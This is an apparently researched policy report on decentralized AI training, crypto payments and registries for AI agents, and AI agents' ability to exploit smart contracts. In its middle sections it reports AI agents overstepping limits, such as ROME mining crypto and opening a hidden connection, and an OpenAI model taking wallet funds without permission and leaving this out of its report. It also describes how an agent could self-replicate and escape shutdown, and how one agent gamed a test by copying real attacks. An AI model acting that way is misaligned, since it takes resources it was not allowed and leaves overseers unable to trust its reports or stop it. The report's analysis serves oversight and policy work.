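Epoch doubts that decentralized networks can attract enough hardware, and thinks their training runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It uses two earlier projects to estimate how large the networks might become. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. These comparisons are generous, because they assume that people would contribute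 AI chips as readily as volunteers lent their home computers or miners bought machines for a currency that was rising in value.

The record for 2026 supports that conclusion. Epoch put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³ operations. Twenty-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, but no published run seems to have exceeded Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³. One year is not enough to establish a new trend, especially when a single run can set the record.

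Slow connections limit these networks less than they seem to, and a shortage of chips is more likely to hold them back. INTELLECT-1 spent 8.3 minutes communicating after every 38 minutes of training, while Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large, spent 70 seconds after every 20 minutes. Epoch expects existing methods to allow much larger runs. But each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, and a server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars.

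### Whether decentralized computing is cheaper

Companies often advertise large savings. Theta claimed in late 2025 to rent out Nvidia processors for 50 to 70 per cent less than its competitors, and Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85 per cent compared with Amazon's cloud. Allen and colleagues, who cite both figures, found no systematic comparison to support such claims for AI training, and Covenant-72B's report doesn't compare its efficiency with that of training in a single data centre.

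The hourly price of a processor can be misleading because it doesn't show how much training the processor does in that hour. Suppose a data centre charges $2.50 an hour and a network charges $1, a saving of 60 per cent. Pluralis reports that its run was 63 per cent as efficient as training on a centralized set of H100 processors. At that rate, work that costs $2.50 in the data centre would cost $1.59 on the network. If the method also needed 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality, as DiLoCo does with eight participants, the cost would rise to $2.38, leaving almost no saving.

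Discarded work adds to the cost of training. Covenant-72B's network left out about 30 per cent of the updates it received, but someone still had to pay for the electricity and hardware used to produce them. If new tokens cover these costs, the training may look cheap to the developer while token investors pay for it.

The savings are more plausible for running models than for training them. A job such as summarizing a pile of documents needs few processors and can wait, so Allen and colleagues consider it a promising use for these networks.

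### Finding someone to regulate

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that governments find large data centres attractive to regulate because they are easy to detect and only a few organizations own them. By contrast, a server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, so nobody would notice it on a satellite picture or in a region's electricity use. Plenty of hardware is also outside the largest sites. Epoch puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and the largest data centres each hold less than 2 per cent of it.

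Laws that apply to developers could also fail to cover a training network. European Union law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's main law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws place duties on the model's developer, but it isn't obvious who the developer is if thousands of anonymous people train the model under rules that token holders can change.

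A network could cross both of these thresholds while remaining far behind the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about 21 times less computation than the European limit and about 210 times less than the Californian one. If growth returned to 20-fold a year, reaching the European limit would take about one year and reaching the Californian one just under two.

Large companies may also spread a training run over several sites. This is a different problem because a single company would still be responsible for every site, though inspectors would have more of them to visit. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the difficulty of finding five gigawatts of power in one place encourages companies to use several sites, while the chips' need to communicate constantly favours using one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes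 a run spread over a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will build data centres of several gigawatts first.

Existing networks are much less anonymous than feared. Covenant AI published its model under its own name, and its founder, Sam Dare, speaks for it in public. A court could order the company to stop, or order Cloudflare to close the storage that participants used to exchange updates. It could also bar exchanges from trading TAO, which would make the rewards hard to spend. Pluralis controls its training run even more directly. It operates a server that admits or rejects participants and gives each machine a short-lived credential, so the company can exclude anyone by refusing to renew it.

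A dispute in April 2026 showed how much power a few people can have over a supposedly ownerless network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused one of its founders, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it. Three people hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. Covenant claimed that Steeves in effect controlled all three and that he had suspended token payments to its subnets. Steeves responded publicly but did not address the accusations. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell 15 per cent within two hours. If Covenant's account is right, a regulator who wanted to cut off a training run's funding could have approached Steeves.

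Organizers could remove some of these weak points. Participants can move their files to another storage company, and Avraham and colleagues say they want to build a network without central coordination. A future network might also have anonymous founders. Rules for chips would then work better than rules for developers, because a chip that needs regular permission to run would need it no matter who owned it or where it was.

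Publishing model weights limits what any of these measures can achieve. Covenant AI has released both the finished model and copies saved during training. If a government stopped a similar run halfway through, anyone with enough hardware could continue from the last public copy. Pluralis wants to eventually prevent this by making it impossible for any participant to obtain all of a model's weights. Shutting down the network would then end access to the model, but outside researchers could not inspect the weights. Pluralis has not yet achieved this, because its own machines saved copies of the parts of Pluralis-8B to cloud storage.

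### Spreading power

Supporters see the difficulty of stopping such networks as an advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called decentralized training a "political technology" because it could let people outside the largest companies take part in developing AI. Anyone who shares Buterin's fear that a very small group could use AI to take control has a reason to want such networks. A government could abuse the power to forbid training, just as it could abuse a switch for AI chips.

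So far the networks have spread this power only modestly. Covenant-72B was open to anyone in principle, but taking part required expensive servers, and a few people held the keys to the network beneath it. Open models from ordinary companies currently do more to spread access. Even Prime Intellect relies on them. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the company rewrote its coding assistant with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For now, a regulator worried about dangerous models that anyone can download would do better to begin with the companies that release them.

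## What changes when AI agents hold their own money?

Programs can also receive the tokens that people earn for lending their computers to a training network, because a ledger account is just a pair of keys, which software can create in a fraction of a second. This makes crypto attractive for AI agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

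### Why crypto suits software

Banks ask new customers for a passport or a company registration, and an AI agent has neither. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues that agents will remain mere tools as long as they depend on people's bank accounts, and proposes that they hold their own crypto, sell services and pay for their own computing power and electricity. But most agents have an owner who could lend them a payment card. Crypto's lack of identity checks matters mainly to an owner who wants to stay anonymous, or to an agent that no longer has an owner.

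Card fees are a more ordinary obstacle. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate as 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about 30 times the price. According to Allen and colleagues, earlier attempts at tiny web payments failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can apply a rule instead. But its owner could also avoid a card fee on each purchase by opening an account with the seller and paying a monthly bill, and Allen and colleagues say the crypto industry still has to show with numbers that its payments work better than centralized ones.

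Nobody can reverse a payment on the ledger. That protects a seller from customers who cancel payment after receiving the goods, but an agent that falls for a fraud cannot get its money back.

### Paying with x402

The most widely used system for such payments is x402, which *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) says Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, released in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers reserved for payments decades ago. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs a tenth of a cent:

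1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization for that sum and sends it with a second request.
4. A facilitator, usually a company, submits the authorization to the ledger and pays the ledger's fee.
5. The server sends the forecast.

The price is usually in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer holds reserves to keep its value at one dollar. The facilitator cannot raise the amount or redirect the payment, because the agent's signature covers both the amount and the recipient. But *Five Attacks* warns that the agent cannot verify that the facilitator is doing its job properly. The payment also stands even if the forecast never arrives.

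*Hardening x402* (2026) repeats an estimate that x402 was handling $600 million a year in early 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much less. In the 280 days to 23 June 2026, it counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, a ledger that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, and at most $9 million on the Solana blockchain. Together that is about $69 million a year. Counting every transfer of the technical type that x402 uses would have given $772 million on Base alone, which may help explain the higher estimates.

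Most of the $44.1 million was not ordinary trade either:

| Payments on Base | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: between wallets that appear to be linked | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: no link found | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98 per cent of the money back to the wallet that had funded the group. Inflating the number of payments costs whoever does it almost nothing, because facilitators pay the ledger's fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000.

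Some internal payments may be real purchases by customers of a company that keeps many wallets, and some unattributed payments may be fake. Ling and colleagues therefore put genuine trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue.

### Looking up a stranger in the ERC-8004 registry

An agent that hires another for a $500 job needs a reason to trust it. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, started operating on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. An owner enters an agent in an identity registry, which issues a numbered token linked to a description of the agent's services. A customer can find the agent there, read its ratings in a reputation registry, and hire it. After the job, the customer submits a score with a label such as "uptime" and can attach proof of payment. A third registry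 is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work, such as zero-knowledge proofs, but it was not yet running on the main ledgers in May 2026.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 agent registrations on three ledgers up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. That leaves roughly 12,000 agents, some of which may not work.

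The ratings are in worse condition. The registry stops an owner's registered accounts from rating the owner's agent, but the owner can open new accounts and use those instead. Xiong and colleagues identified between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the ledger, as probable Sybil accounts. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 16 per cent of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87 per cent of those on Base with no ratings. Faking a reputation typically cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two ledgers.

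One hostile rating can also ruin a long record, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants the average to be t submits

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so a single score of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The standard's designers expect users to count only ratings from reviewers they trust, which would prevent this, but the services meant to assess reviewers did not yet exist. Owners can also sell an agent's identity token, and the buyer gets ratings that a different agent may have earned.

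### A wallet does not make an agent unstoppable

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an AI system that acts on its own and that nobody can shut down. A smart contract can be almost impossible to stop, but it only follows fixed rules. An AI agent can use its own judgement, but whoever controls the computer it runs on can switch it off. Giving the agent a wallet does not make it autonomous or unstoppable. The agent also cannot avoid shutdown by running on the ledger, because a language model needs too much computing power to run there.

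The operator can usually take the money as well, by copying the private key from the server. A trusted execution environment could hide the key, but the operator could still unplug the machine.

To become unstoppable, an agent would have to rent servers that its operator doesn't control, copy itself onto them, and replace the copies faster than people find them. Someone could deliberately build an agent to do this, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions. Allen and colleagues point out that acquiring resources and staying in operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent might pursue them even if nobody had told it to.

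Money would make this easier, but the agent would need an income. At $2.50 an hour, one AI processor costs $60 a day. All the x402 sales that Ling and colleagues could trace to a catalogued service came to about $670 a day, enough for eleven processors. Their upper estimate would pay for about 1,200. These figures suggest that honest work for other agents could not yet support many runaway systems. They do not set a limit, because an agent might also trade, steal or receive donations, and a small model can run on cheaper hardware.

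### What tests of self-replication have found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including the model's weights, on other machines without human supervision. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this. Allen and colleagues summarize two studies from 2025, one by Pan and colleagues and one by Black and colleagues. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports newer tests in which agents had to break into other machines and copy themselves there.

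| Skill | Result in tests |
|---|---|
| Starting a separate copy on the same machine | existing models succeeded (Pan and colleagues) |
| Renting cloud servers and writing programs that spread themselves | models succeeded on many tasks (Black and colleagues) |
| Passing identity checks | models struggled (Black and colleagues) |
| Hacking another machine and copying itself there | some publicly available models succeeded (the 2026 tests) |
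| Finding resources, avoiding detection and continuing to spread without help | neither 2025 study showed this |

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rated the older study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for autonomous replication and the one by Black and colleagues as weak evidence against it. Black and colleagues' negative result may already be out of date, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months.

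The 2026 tests are more worrying, especially since anyone can obtain the models that succeeded. But the tests mainly show what a person could direct an agent to do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that an agent acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers.

### Incidents involving crypto

The clearest case of an agent seeking crypto without instructions is ROME, an agent trained by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, the company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers. ROME had diverted some of its training processors to mining cryptocurrency, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized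 crypto mining* quotes the researchers' explanation that neither action was requested in a prompt. They attributed both to reinforcement learning, which can lead a model to try actions that nobody intended.

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on one of Ethereum's test networks. It failed to get free ones, so it used a funded wallet without permission, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens had little real value. The model then left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The omission is more troubling than the amount spent, because an owner who relies on an agent to report its own spending may never discover a problem.

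At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) described a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals can set up such an agent and collect the proceeds themselves, so the case does not show that the agent was working for its own survival. No public case appears to show an agent that, outside a test, earned money, used it to pay for its own hosting, and survived serious attempts to shut it down.

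### Contracts that pay for crimes

A smart contract could also offer a reward for a crime and pay whoever committed it, without either side knowing the other. Allen and colleagues give a harmless example in which someone offers money for vandalizing the Washington Monument. Before attaching a red balloon to it, the culprit sends the contract a cryptographic commitment to the words "red balloon", then reveals the words once the news has reported the stunt. An oracle then uses a language model to check whether the reports mention a red balloon, and the contract pays if they do.

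A language model lets a smart contract interpret a news story, which older contracts could not do because they were simple programs. Such a contract could reward someone for stealing a company's documents or exposing a whistleblower. It might also let an agent with a wallet pay people for physical acts that the agent could not perform itself.

Police can still trace payments on a public ledger, though privacy tools make this harder. The company that runs the oracle can also have its model refuse suspicious questions. But a question about a red balloon looks innocent unless the model can see the contract that sent it, and criminals could set up an oracle that refuses no questions. Allen and colleagues present this as a future risk.

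### Limits that an owner can set

Smart contracts can also restrain agents. Suppose an owner keeps $10,000 in a contract and gives an agent a key that expires after a week. The contract lets the agent spend up to $50 a day. Payments beyond that limit wait 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel them. If the agent suddenly makes 100 payments in an hour, a circuit breaker suspends the key. A hacker who takes over the agent on Monday can steal only about $150 by Wednesday, provided the owner cancels the delayed payments.

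These limits work whatever the agent's goals are, because the agent never holds the key to the main account. They are available now, although the standards are unsettled. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents were final.

A spending cap limits the owner's losses but not the harm to others, since an agent could do a lot of damage with a $50 server. Even with a cap of $50 a day per agent, a company with 1,000 agents could lose $50,000 a day if they all had the same flaw. The cap also covers only the owner's account, so an agent that earns money elsewhere can create a second account with no limits. An owner who wants an unrestrained agent can leave the limits out.

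### Deposits and reputations

Customers could require agents to put down a deposit, or stake. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes slashing the stakes of agents that break the rules and suspending their payments. It is an unreviewed working paper from a foundation that promotes its own token for this purpose. Allen and colleagues argue more generally for explicit penalties, because they think AI agents respond less than people do to the threat of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

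A deposit still deters cheating only if its value multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If an agent's owner could sell a customer's data for $10,000 and investigators would trace one leak in 20, the deposit would have to exceed $200,000. Few sellers who charge one cent per answer could afford that. The deposit also deters the owner more reliably than the agent.

Public identities with ratings are cheaper, but Allen and colleagues object that an owner gets a bad reputation only after doing harm. On an ordinary platform, the operator can suspend a dishonest seller and refund the customers, but a public ledger has no such operator. An anonymous owner can also abandon a ruined identity and register a new one for a few cents. A good reputation therefore restrains owners only while it is worth more than they could gain by abusing it. A trusted authority could check who was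 behind each account, but the registries were meant to remove the need for one.

*AgentValve* (2026) tries to limit how much a customer can lose instead of predicting who is honest. In its trust network, established agents decide how much to risk on others. If they extend a total of $100 to a group, its members still have only $100 of trust to share, even if they create a thousand new identities. Honest newcomers without connections face the same limit.

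### Who can still step in

An agent that nobody can persuade or punish still depends on companies that can refuse to serve it.

Hosting companies can delete an agent's servers and demand identification from new customers. The identification requirement was one of the obstacles in the replication tests. If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the model's developer can cut it off too. An agent that runs an open model can avoid that, and it might find less careful hosts on the decentralized networks that rent out strangers' computers.

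Stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins an agent holds. Circle and Tether, the two largest, already freeze coins when authorities enforce sanctions. x402, the main payment system for agents, relies mostly on Circle's USDC, which gives one American company considerable power over them. The facilitators that relay x402 payments are another point of control, because a single one handles 64 per cent of those payments on Base. An agent could bypass facilitators by submitting payments itself. It could also exchange its stablecoins for ether, which nobody can freeze, before the issuer acted.

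American financial regulation has mainly applied to exchanges, which check their customers' identities and can stop an agent from turning crypto into dollars. Guidance from 2013 treats exchanges as money transmitters but exempts people who merely use a virtual currency. An agent that sells its services for crypto and uses it to rent servers may never need an exchange.

### Who is liable

If a company runs an agent that steals, the company is the obvious defendant, though it may dispute how much it could have foreseen. Liability is unsettled when no person directs the agent's transactions. The agent's creator may have published the code and had no further involvement, while someone else funded the wallet and a third person rented the first server.

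The nearest precedents involve Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. American guidance from 2019 classified such mixers as money transmitters, and prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands brought cases against Tornado Cash's developers. Allen and colleagues explain that the argument depends on whether someone worked to keep the service running, which amounts to operating a business, and not on who first wrote the code. An autonomous agent may do that work itself, and it is unclear to whom the law would then apply.

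One proposal is to give blockchain systems legal personality, like that of companies, so that victims could sue an agent directly. But the agent could have no money left by the time it lost the case, and its owners might prefer that victims sue it instead of them. Holding the person who deploys an agent responsible for everything it does would give them a reason to set spending limits and keep a way to switch it off. This would not help when nobody could identify that person. Buterin suggests extending liability to the companies that build AI systems, which would give victims someone to sue in some of those cases. For an open model, that could mean holding a developer responsible for software it can no longer change or withdraw.

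## What happens to smart contracts when AI can find their bugs?

Smart contracts that limit an AI agent's spending, hold deposits, count votes or pay out grants work only if they have no bugs. Anyone can study a contract on a public ledger for as long as they like, and whoever finds a flaw may be able to take everything the contract holds. The best-known case is the theft from The DAO.

### The theft from The DAO

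The DAO was an investment fund without managers. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, or about 14 per cent of all the ether in existence. Members were to vote on which projects to fund, and anyone who disagreed could leave and take their share to a new, smaller DAO.

The flaw was that The DAO's contract sent a departing member's ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. If the recipient was another smart contract, the payment triggered that contract's code, which could request a second withdrawal before The DAO had recorded the first. On 17 June someone used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

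The thief could not yet spend the stolen ether, because it had gone into a new DAO whose rules locked it there for about four weeks. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money to safety. Ethereum's developers proposed that miners refuse all transactions involving the stolen ether, but dropped the plan when researchers showed that attackers could use it to overload the miners' computers. The remaining option was to rewrite the ledger and move the ether to a contract from which members could reclaim it.

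Opponents of the change pointed out that The DAO's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it. They also feared that if the community reversed one transaction, governments would ask it to reverse others. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether as a legitimate reward for reading the code carefully. Supporters replied that this was plainly theft and would leave a thief with about 4 per cent of a currency less than a year old. In an informal vote weighted by ether held, 87 per cent favoured the change, but the voters held only about 5.5 per cent of all ether. The change went ahead on 20 July.

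### What Buterin's advice looks like now

Buterin's advice that summer included delays and guardians with limited powers, which help only if somebody notices an attack in time. Independent implementations and formal proofs are meant to stop an attack from succeeding at all.

A few months later, an attack crashed many computers running Ethereum's most popular software, but the network kept running because other computers used a separately written program. A contract could use the same idea by paying out only when two programs from different teams agree. But separate teams often make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Two teams that use the same AI model to write their code may be even less independent.

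A formal proof covers every possible use of a contract, whereas a test covers one. Let B be the ether a fund holds and S the total of its members' recorded balances. The fund can pay everyone as long as

B ≥ S.

To prove that this always holds, a program checks that it holds at the start and that no function can break it. A deposit of x adds x to both sides, and a correct withdrawal subtracts x from both. The DAO's withdrawal subtracted x from B, then let outside code run before subtracting x from S. If B and S were equal beforehand, B was smaller than S when the outside code ran, so the proof would have failed at that step.

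Language models can help write such proofs, and a much simpler program can check them, so nobody has to trust the model. People still have to choose the right property to prove.

### Most of the money goes through stolen keys and deceived staff

Exploiting faulty code is not the main way thieves steal cryptocurrency. The table's figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on ledgers. The later figures come from the data site DefiLlama, as reported in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026).

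| Year | Total stolen | Largest theft | How the thieves got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.7 billion | Ronin, about $620 million | stolen keys |
| 2023 | $1.8 billion | Mixin, about $200 million | breach at a cloud provider |
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | DMM Bitcoin, about $305 million | deceived employee of a wallet company |
| 2025 | $2.72 billion | Bybit, $1.4 billion | deceived signers |
| 2026, to 31 October | $8.74 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | hijacked signing system |

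Chainalysis attributed 44 per cent of the 2024 total to stolen private keys. The Bybit theft alone made up about half of the 2025 total, while the two largest thefts through faulty code, from the exchanges Cetus and Balancer, together made up 13 per cent. The security company CertiK's totals are higher than DefiLlama's, at $3.35 billion for 2025 and $9.2 billion for the first ten months of 2026. Its November figure of $268.2 million would bring the 2026 total through November to about $9.5 billion. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) attributes 77 per cent of November's losses to eleven breached wallets.

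These totals are rough. Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses* gives another company's figure for November. About half of that was stolen from a French bank's own account, and the thieves may later have converted the money into cryptocurrency.

The Bybit theft shows how little sound cryptography helps when people don't know what they are signing. The exchange kept much of its ether in a smart-contract wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the wallet's software, then altered the web page that Bybit's staff used. On 21 February 2025 the page showed the signers a routine transfer, but the message they signed replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. The attackers then took about 400,000 ether. Every signature was genuine, and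 the ledger worked as designed. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

The signers could have caught the deception by decoding the message on a separate computer. Officials who signed a weekly permission for AI chips, or a report that released a laboratory's deposit, would need to take the same precaution.

Binance's much larger loss, on 29 October 2026, was similar. IBTimes Australia's *Binance Hack Explained* reports that the attacker obtained valid signatures from Binance's wallets on ten blockchains within about half an hour. Investigators think the attacker had gained control of the system that approved withdrawals. Stablecoin issuers froze about half of the money, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded*, but they could not freeze about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether.

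### What AI agents can do in tests

In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that thieves had exploited since 2020. An AI agent received a simulated copy of the ledger and had an hour to profit from the contract's flaw. Ten models made eight attempts at each contract. Together they succeeded on 207, or 51 per cent, and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

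Models may have read about old thefts during training, so the researchers also tested them on contracts exploited after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts, taking a simulated $3.7 million. The combined total for it and two other models was up to $4.6 million. The simulated amount taken from recent contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the value, so this trend could easily be misleading.

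The most informative experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, and exploiting them yielded $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker independently used one of the flaws to steal about $1,000.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether AI agents can detect, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 flaws from 40 security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on exploiting them, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Scores were lower for detection and repair. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, which covers a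 slightly different first version of the benchmark, gives top scores of 45.6 per cent for detection and 41.5 per cent for repair.

The 71 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. The exploit test used only 24 flaws, according to Cantina's *EVMbench Is a Line in the Sand for Onchain Security*, and ran on an almost empty ledger. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, found at least four flaws in the full set that were labelled high severity but could not be exploited in practice.

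*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts to exploit them succeeded. These agents had to work out the whole attack on a copy of the real ledger without hints. SCONE-bench's agents also had no hints, but they got eight attempts and started with a million tokens to spend.

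A test by a16z crypto shows how easily such scores can mislead. GPT-5.4 first succeeded on 10 of 20 past thefts involving manipulated prices, but a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* explains that the agent had looked up the real attackers' transactions and used them as a guide. Once the researchers blocked this, it succeeded on two, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System*. Expert guidance raised the rate to 70 per cent, but the researchers had written it after studying the same 20 thefts.

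In the newest study, *CyberChainBench* (June 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues assembled 541 real thefts and used 200 to test exploitation by AI agents. They told each agent which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had. GPT-5.5 captured an average of 43.7 per cent of what the original thieves had taken, with each case capped at 100 per cent. Its simulated takings totalled $57.4 million, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 per cent overall and 38.8 per cent on thefts from 2025 onwards, so memory of old cases explains only part of its result.

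| Test | Model | What the agent knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, recent thefts | Claude Opus 4.5 | the contract | 13 of 20 exploited |
| EVMbench | GPT-5.3-Codex | the contract's code | 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | five agents | the contract | 0 of 110 attempts |
| a16z crypto, after the fix | GPT-5.4 | the contract and type of flaw | 2 of 20 exploited |
| CyberChainBench | GPT-5.5 | the faulty function and type of flaw | 43.7% of the original profit |

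The tests differ too much to show a trend, but they suggest that agents have been better at spotting real flaws than at profiting from them without help. Companies have released stronger models since June, so that may no longer be true. Cheaper models are gaining the ability too. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 per cent at 37 cents per case.

### Who gains from cheap scanning?

Suppose a scan costs c, a share v of contracts have a flaw that the scan can exploit, and an average flaw is worth V. Scanning strangers' contracts is profitable when

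V > c/v.

In the experiment on new contracts, scanning each contract cost $1.22 and 2 of the 2,849 contracts were found to have a flaw, so finding one flaw cost $1,738. The average flaw was worth $1,847, which left a profit of $109 per flaw, not counting anyone's time. But the number of tokens a model needed for a successful attack had fallen by about two thirds in six months. If the whole cost of scanning fell as much, the total profit from the two flaws would rise from $218 to about $2,500.

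An attacker can profit from two flawed contracts out of 2,849, whereas defenders have to protect all of them. An outsider who reports a flaw also earns less than a thief who exploits it. If developers pay outsiders 10 per cent of the money at risk, searching for flaws is worthwhile for them only when the average flaw puts more than about $17,400 at risk.

The developer is in a better position than either, because it can scan its own contract before anyone else sees it. A hundred scans at $1.22 cost $122. If each scan independently had a one in three chance of finding a given flaw, all ten in a set of ten would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice, one model tends to miss the same things repeatedly, so a developer would do better to use several models and a human auditor. Peng and colleagues found that all or nearly all of their agents detected the flaws behind six of the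 22 thefts, so a scan before release might have prevented those six.

False alarms burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can test each suspected flaw in a simulator and discard those that yield no money. A developer who did the same would discard real flaws that the AI agent had found but could not yet exploit.

Repairing bugs is also difficult. GPT-5.5's patches blocked the attack and kept the contract usable in only 23.4 per cent of 94 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9 per cent of the attacks, but 98.9 per cent of its patches still failed, mostly because they also blocked legitimate users. A human engineer would normally review a patch before using it, so these scores understate what a careful team could do with the same models.

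Loss figures suggest that attackers may have an edge, though they don't show how much AI contributed. DefiLlama counted 325 incidents in the first ten months of 2026, up from 120 in the same months of 2025. Excluding each year's largest theft, Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026, losses more than doubled, from about $1.1 billion to about $2.4 billion. Frances notes that losses fell by 5 per cent without Binance, but that comparison still includes Bybit.

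Better models probably make new contracts safer, if developers use them to check for bugs before release, and old contracts more dangerous. Developers checking a contract before release can use only the models available then, but an attacker can use any model that appears while the contract still holds money.

### An AI rule that nobody can change

Suppose that two laboratories put $1 billion each into a contract that enforces an AI agreement for ten years. To make the promise credible, they give nobody the power to alter the code. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone finds a usable flaw, the chance over ten years is

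1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

The yearly chance may well rise as models improve. The laboratories are also among the most likely to find the flaw, because a leading developer may have an unreleased model that is better at finding flaws than anything the contract's auditors could use. A laboratory could then recover its deposit and break the agreement without paying the penalty.

Nobody could repair the contract, even if a friendly researcher found the flaw first. In 2017 a user accidentally triggered a flaw in wallet software from the company Parity, freezing about 514,000 ether, then worth some $150 million. Ethereum's community declined to change the ledger to release the funds. Developers also rejected calls to reverse the transactions after the Bybit theft. The rescue of The DAO's money is therefore a poor precedent.

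A very simple contract can avoid much of this danger. If it only holds money until a date or until certain people sign, engineers may be able to prove all the properties that matter. Proof becomes much harder once the contract has to interpret evidence, calculate penalties and handle appeals.

### An AI rule that administrators can change

Many contracts have two parts so that people can repair them. The first, called a proxy, keeps a permanent address and holds the money. It forwards every request to a second contract that contains the rules, and administrators can switch the proxy to a new version of that contract. Of the 541 exploited contracts in CyberChainBench, 153 had a proxy.

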